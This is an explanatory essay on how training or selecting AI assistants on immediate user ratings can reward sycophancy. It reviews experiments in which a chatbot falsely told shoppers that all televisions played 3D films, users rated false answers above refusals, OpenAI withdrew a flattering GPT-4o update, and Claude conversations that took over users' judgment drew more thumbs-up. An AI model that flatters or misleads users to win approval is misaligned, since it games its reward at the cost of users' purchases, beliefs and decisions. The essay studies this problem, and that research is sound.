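A developer who had only the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two versions, with the one trained on immediate approval very slightly ahead. Their average benefit to users differed by 0.59, or about 0.8 standard deviations. Leaving the shop without buying anything scores 0, so people who used the chatbot trained on immediate approval did no better on average than if they had left, and probably a little worse.

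The stakes were low, since participants spent about five minutes on an imaginary purchase. The chatbot's answers had been written in advance, and the researchers measured benefit as a score for meeting a requirement they had assigned. The training preferences came from a language model. Liang and colleagues checked its judgments by asking 30 people about each of ten scenarios, and in all ten the majority preferred the same chatbot as the model did.

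### Why this is more than regression to the mean

Regression to the mean moves the expected benefit of highly rated responses towards the average, but not below it. In Liang and colleagues' simulations, training on immediate approval raised satisfaction while benefit fell steadily and became negative. One model ended with an average rating of about 4.9 out of 5 and an average benefit of −0.71, so regression can't be the whole explanation.

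The experiment with people had no untrained chatbot for comparison, but its two versions support the same conclusion. Suppose a developer fitted a line to the results from the version trained on later approval, to predict benefit from the immediate rating. At a rating of 3.74, any such line would predict a benefit close to 0.43, that version's average. Even if ratings were unrelated to benefit, 0.43 would be the best guess. The other version's actual benefit was −0.16, which no amount of shrinkage fitted to the first version's results would have predicted.

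The relation between rating and benefit changed. In one example, a shopper needed a television that could play 3D films. Two of the three available models could, and the listing for the cheapest lacked this information. The chatbot trained on immediate approval claimed that all three could, and the shopper bought the cheapest. The chatbot trained on later approval pointed out the missing information and recommended the cheaper of the two suitable models.

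If a chatbot gives good news only when it is true, a pleased shopper is usually about to make a good purchase. Once the chatbot has learned to give good news regardless, shoppers are equally pleased whether their purchases will be good or bad, and their ratings differ only because of other things, such as tone or mood. Training can therefore lower ρ by removing the truthful differences in what the chatbot tells shoppers, which their ratings used to reflect.

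The reported significance tests fit this account. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with benefit for the chatbot trained on later approval (p = 0.0005) but not for the one trained on immediate approval (p = 0.47). Liang and colleagues don't give the correlations themselves. If each of the 100 people per version counts as one observation, the p-values imply correlations of about 0.34 and 0.07, though the second could be negative.

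Finding one correlation significant and another not is weak evidence that the two differ. On the same assumption, the difference between 0.34 and 0.07 is only borderline significant. The large gap in benefit at nearly equal ratings is much stronger evidence that training changed what a rating means.

After an assistant is trained on ratings, ρ may be much lower among its drafts, so a developer who measured ρ before the training has to measure it again on the new drafts.

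The training method may also affect how much people benefit. In the simulations, one method used a reward model to score newly generated responses throughout training, while another learned directly from a fixed set of comparisons. Both reached almost the same satisfaction, but benefit fell to −0.71 with the reward model and −0.51 with the fixed comparisons.

### Asking again once the outcome is known

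The later ratings reflected the difference in benefit between the two chatbots better than the immediate ones did. After participants had learned about their purchases, the average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate approval fell by 1.09 points, while the other's hardly changed. The more beneficial chatbot was then rated 1.06 points higher. Some of this agreement comes from the study's design, because participants gave the second rating just after learning the fact that largely determines the benefit score.

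Training on later approval barely lowered immediate satisfaction (3.69 against 3.74). Liang and colleagues attribute the improvement to where the prediction of the outcome comes from. A person who rates a conversation as it ends has to guess how the purchase will go, and the chatbot can influence that guess by exaggerating. In their method, a separate simulation predicts the outcome without access to the conversation. A false claim about 3D films can't change the simulation's prediction about the television, so it doesn't increase the chatbot's reward.

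The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model instead of a 70-billion-parameter one, average benefit fell from 0.18 to 0.12, which was still well above the −0.71 with immediate approval.

However, people can only rate the outcomes they learn about. In one test, a shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot trained on later approval claimed that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The shopper bought the more expensive one, for a benefit of 770/950 = 0.81, and would have discovered that its racks were adjustable but not that the cheaper model's were too. Every shopper in that position would make the same mistake in the later rating, so the error is stable. In the simulations, satisfaction matched benefit better when the shopper learned the full details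 of all the products.

A study can also miss benefits that arrive after its follow-up ends. Suppose each month's benefit is given a fraction γ of the previous month's weight. By a result from Liang and colleagues, a follow-up from month 0 to month N can miss at most a share γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two responses. With γ = 0.9, half a year of follow-up could miss up to 48% of that difference, and two years could miss up to 7%. For the advice about changing jobs, a rating after three weeks would come before most of the consequences.

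Simulating outcomes avoids the wait for real ones, but it requires a model that can predict them. A table can show whether a television plays 3D films, but not whether someone will be happy at a smaller firm two years from now. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages.

### Explanations that satisfied people without teaching them

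In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) measured ratings and results for 189 people who were learning when retired Americans should start claiming Social Security. Claiming later raises the monthly payment but leaves fewer years to collect it. Participants chose a claiming age in ten practice cases, with feedback after each, and then in ten test cases without help.

A third of them received informative explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim late to increase the monthly payments. Another third received explanations with no new information, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. The rest saw the right answers without explanation. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves and presented them as coming from an AI agent, so nobody had selected them by rating or trained a model on approval.

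In the test, people who had received informative explanations missed the best claiming age by 2.52 years on average. Those with empty explanations missed it by 3.05 years and those with none by 2.87. The informative explanations therefore beat the empty ones by about 0.6 standard deviations of test error. The ratings showed much smaller differences:

| What people rated | Correlation with test accuracy | Lead of informative over empty explanations (standard deviations) |
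|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the practice section | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| How much the explanations helped them understand | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Satisfaction with the agent | 0.07 | 0.04 |

None of the three leads was statistically significant. For satisfaction with the agent, a further test showed that the two groups were equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The wording of the question seems to matter, since people's answers about whether the explanations had helped matched what they had gained more closely than their answers about whether they had enjoyed the agent.

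The correlations of 0.39 and 0.32 are not estimates of ρ for best-of-n, because they compare different people. Someone who is good at such problems may score well and feel well prepared whatever explanations they receive. Shymanski and colleagues concluded that the ratings were more closely related to people's own performance than to the quality of the explanations. Pooling able and less able users in this way is similar to pooling easy and hard prompts.

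Participants also gave these ratings later, in a survey after the test, which had shown them the error and bonus payment for each answer. Knowing their results didn't lead them to prefer the better explanations, probably because they couldn't tell how they would have done with the other kind. Someone who is unhappy a month after changing jobs similarly can't easily tell whether the advice was bad, while shoppers who learn that a television lacks a promised feature can easily blame the chatbot.

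### True answers, false answers and refusals

Ratings follow quality better when people can judge it immediately. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed each of 599 participants answers to 18 factual questions on subjects such as health, law and physics. AI models had written a true and a false answer to each question, and the researchers had checked them. Each participant saw only one of the two.

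People rated their satisfaction with true answers about 0.75 points higher on a five-point scale than with false ones, and they also judged the true answers more accurate. The true and false versions answer the same question, and best-of-n depends on this kind of comparison. Nahar and colleagues don't give a correlation between satisfaction and truth, but it would be roughly 0.3 if single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the figure they give for satisfaction ratings overall. Averaging many people's ratings would raise the correlation.

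Some participants also saw the AI decline to answer. Those refusals received average ratings between 1.2 and 1.9 points, compared with about 3.0 for false answers and 3.8 for true ones. Under Liang and colleagues' scoring, a refusal would be like leaving the shop with nothing (0), and a false answer that someone relies on would be like buying the wrong product (−1). Participants instead rated false answers above refusals, even though they judged false answers less accurate than true ones. If a set of drafts contained false answers and refusals but no true answer, choosing the draft with the highest rating would therefore nearly always select a false answer.

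A short explanation raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when they were more frequent. The ratings are immediate, and truth is only part of what benefits a user. A false answer about physics may do a user no harm, while one about medicine could be dangerous.

### An accuracy-first assistant and the default

Naveed and Fain measured both approval and quality, but not on the same task. Their four versions of a chatbot differed only in their instructions, so their work involved no training or selection on ratings. In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and then rated it. Average satisfaction was 3.76 for the version told to put accuracy first and 4.41 for the default. Average trust was 3.73 and 4.26, respectively.

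In the other study, 198 other people drafted two emails, one of them a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revised each using feedback from one of the versions. An AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5. After adjustment for first-draft quality, the final emails written with the accuracy-first version scored 0.03 points higher than those written with the default (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18).

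Nobody can calculate ρ from these results, because no participant both rated their satisfaction with an assistant in the policy study and wrote an email in the writing study. The similar writing scores also don't show that the versions are equally useful. Emails improved by an average of 0.30 points after feedback, and the interval allows for a difference between versions of more than half that. Naveed and Fain suggest that the email task may have been too easy to reveal a difference. They cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues with a harder, technical task, in which sycophantic assistance hindered people from correcting their misconceptions.

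It is also unclear why people rated the accuracy-first version lower. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both the assistant's tone and its readiness to disagree. If people disliked only the tone, a developer could make the assistant warmer while keeping it accurate. But if they disliked being contradicted at all, choosing drafts by rating would tend to remove accurate ones, however polite they were.

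### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI gave ordinary users' ratings a larger role in an update to GPT-4o that reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses, so it probably amplified the shift. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks, so their role is plausible but its size is unknown.

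The company says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That is compatible with what happened, because clicks might separate failed answers from acceptable ones quite well, and so correlate with benefit across all responses, but reveal little about which of several well-liked answers helps most. Training and selection on ratings push towards those well-liked answers.

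Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new version against the old one with a small number of users, and the results suggested that they liked the new one. The tests measured thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. This meant that the top-rated version was checked by a second group of raters, who may well have liked flattery as much as the first group did. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it released the update because users seemed to like it, a decision it later called wrong.

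An earlier announcement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is the same kind of remedy as Liang and colleagues' later ratings and would have the same limits when users never learn what a better answer would have done for them.

Neither account reports outcomes for users. OpenAI withdrew the update because of how the model behaved, not because of measured effects on users. The episode is therefore good evidence that a version can win more approval even though its developer judges it worse, but it provides no estimate of the benefit lost.

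### User ratings in conversations with Claude

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has studied ratings from its own users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI classifier to look for conversations that might weaken a user's judgment in any of three ways. The user might come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgment to the assistant, or let it make a personal decision. In the job example, the third would happen if the assistant decided the user should leave and wrote the resignation letter, and the user sent it unchanged.

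The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it doesn't simply reflect a difference between subjects such as relationship advice and programming.

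The classifier also checked for signs that the harm had happened. The share of thumbs-up was again above average in conversations where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted on the assistant's words or judgments against their own values. In some of the latter conversations, people had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives and came back to say they regretted it.

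Approval is low in that group partly because the classifier often identified harm by users' expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to praise it. Some of these users may have clicked after they knew the outcome, which would make their clicks similar to Liang and colleagues' later ratings. People who had adopted false beliefs mostly went on believing them, so they would probably give high ratings later as well. Collecting ratings after the outcome is known therefore helps only with harms that users eventually recognise.

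Sharma and colleagues also ran a best-of-n test. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit responses that took over the user's judgment, and generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers selected the best of n responses, and another model classified whether each response supported the user's loss of judgment. As n increased, the share of such responses among those selected did not change substantially.

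A flat line suggests that the reward model's score was almost unrelated to this property. Suppose half of the responses to a prompt would take over the user's judgment. In the normal model, even a correlation of 0.2 between the score and this property would raise their share among the winners of best-of-32 from 50% to about 70%. The thumbs-up clicks might suggest a strong preference for such responses, but this reward model's scores didn't reflect one. Selecting by those scores didn't make such responses less common either.

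The prompts are not typical, because the researchers kept those most likely to draw out the behaviour. The test also has the same weakness as the gold-score experiments, since a model did the classifying.

### What conversation logs leave out

Sharma and colleagues measured risk, which is different from a loss of benefit. Suppose Claude drafts a message to a user's estranged brother and the user sends it word for word. The classifier might flag the conversation whether the message ends the quarrel or makes it permanent, because the conversation could be identical in both cases. The user might also give a thumbs-up before either happens. A high approval rate for flagged conversations is therefore compatible with either a negative or a positive correlation between rating and benefit.

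Logs record regret only if a user returns to the same conversation and mentions it. If one in ten people who send a drafted message regret it, and one in fifty of those go back to tell the assistant, the log will show regret in 0.2% of cases. Sharma and colleagues say more generally that finding no sign of harm in a conversation isn't evidence that there was none. They analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't link advice to a user's later conversation about its results.

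Only a minority of users rate conversations, and that group also changes over time. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose during 2025, even within the subjects where the risk was greatest. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or the assistant may have made fewer simple mistakes, so that fewer people left ratings to complain about them. For example, if 5 of every 100 rated conversations carry the risk and 20 complaints about simple mistakes disappear, the share rises from 5% to 6.25% without any change in the risky conversations.

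A log also contains only one response at each point in a conversation, so it has no ratings or outcomes for the drafts the user never saw. Sharma and colleagues note that they don't know how people would have rated a response without the risk at the same point in the conversation. Someone in distress might give a thumbs-up to almost any sympathetic reply, including one that encouraged them to make up their own mind. Even with a very large log of clicks, researchers would need a trial with randomly chosen drafts and a later follow-up to separate the effect of the response from that of the situation.
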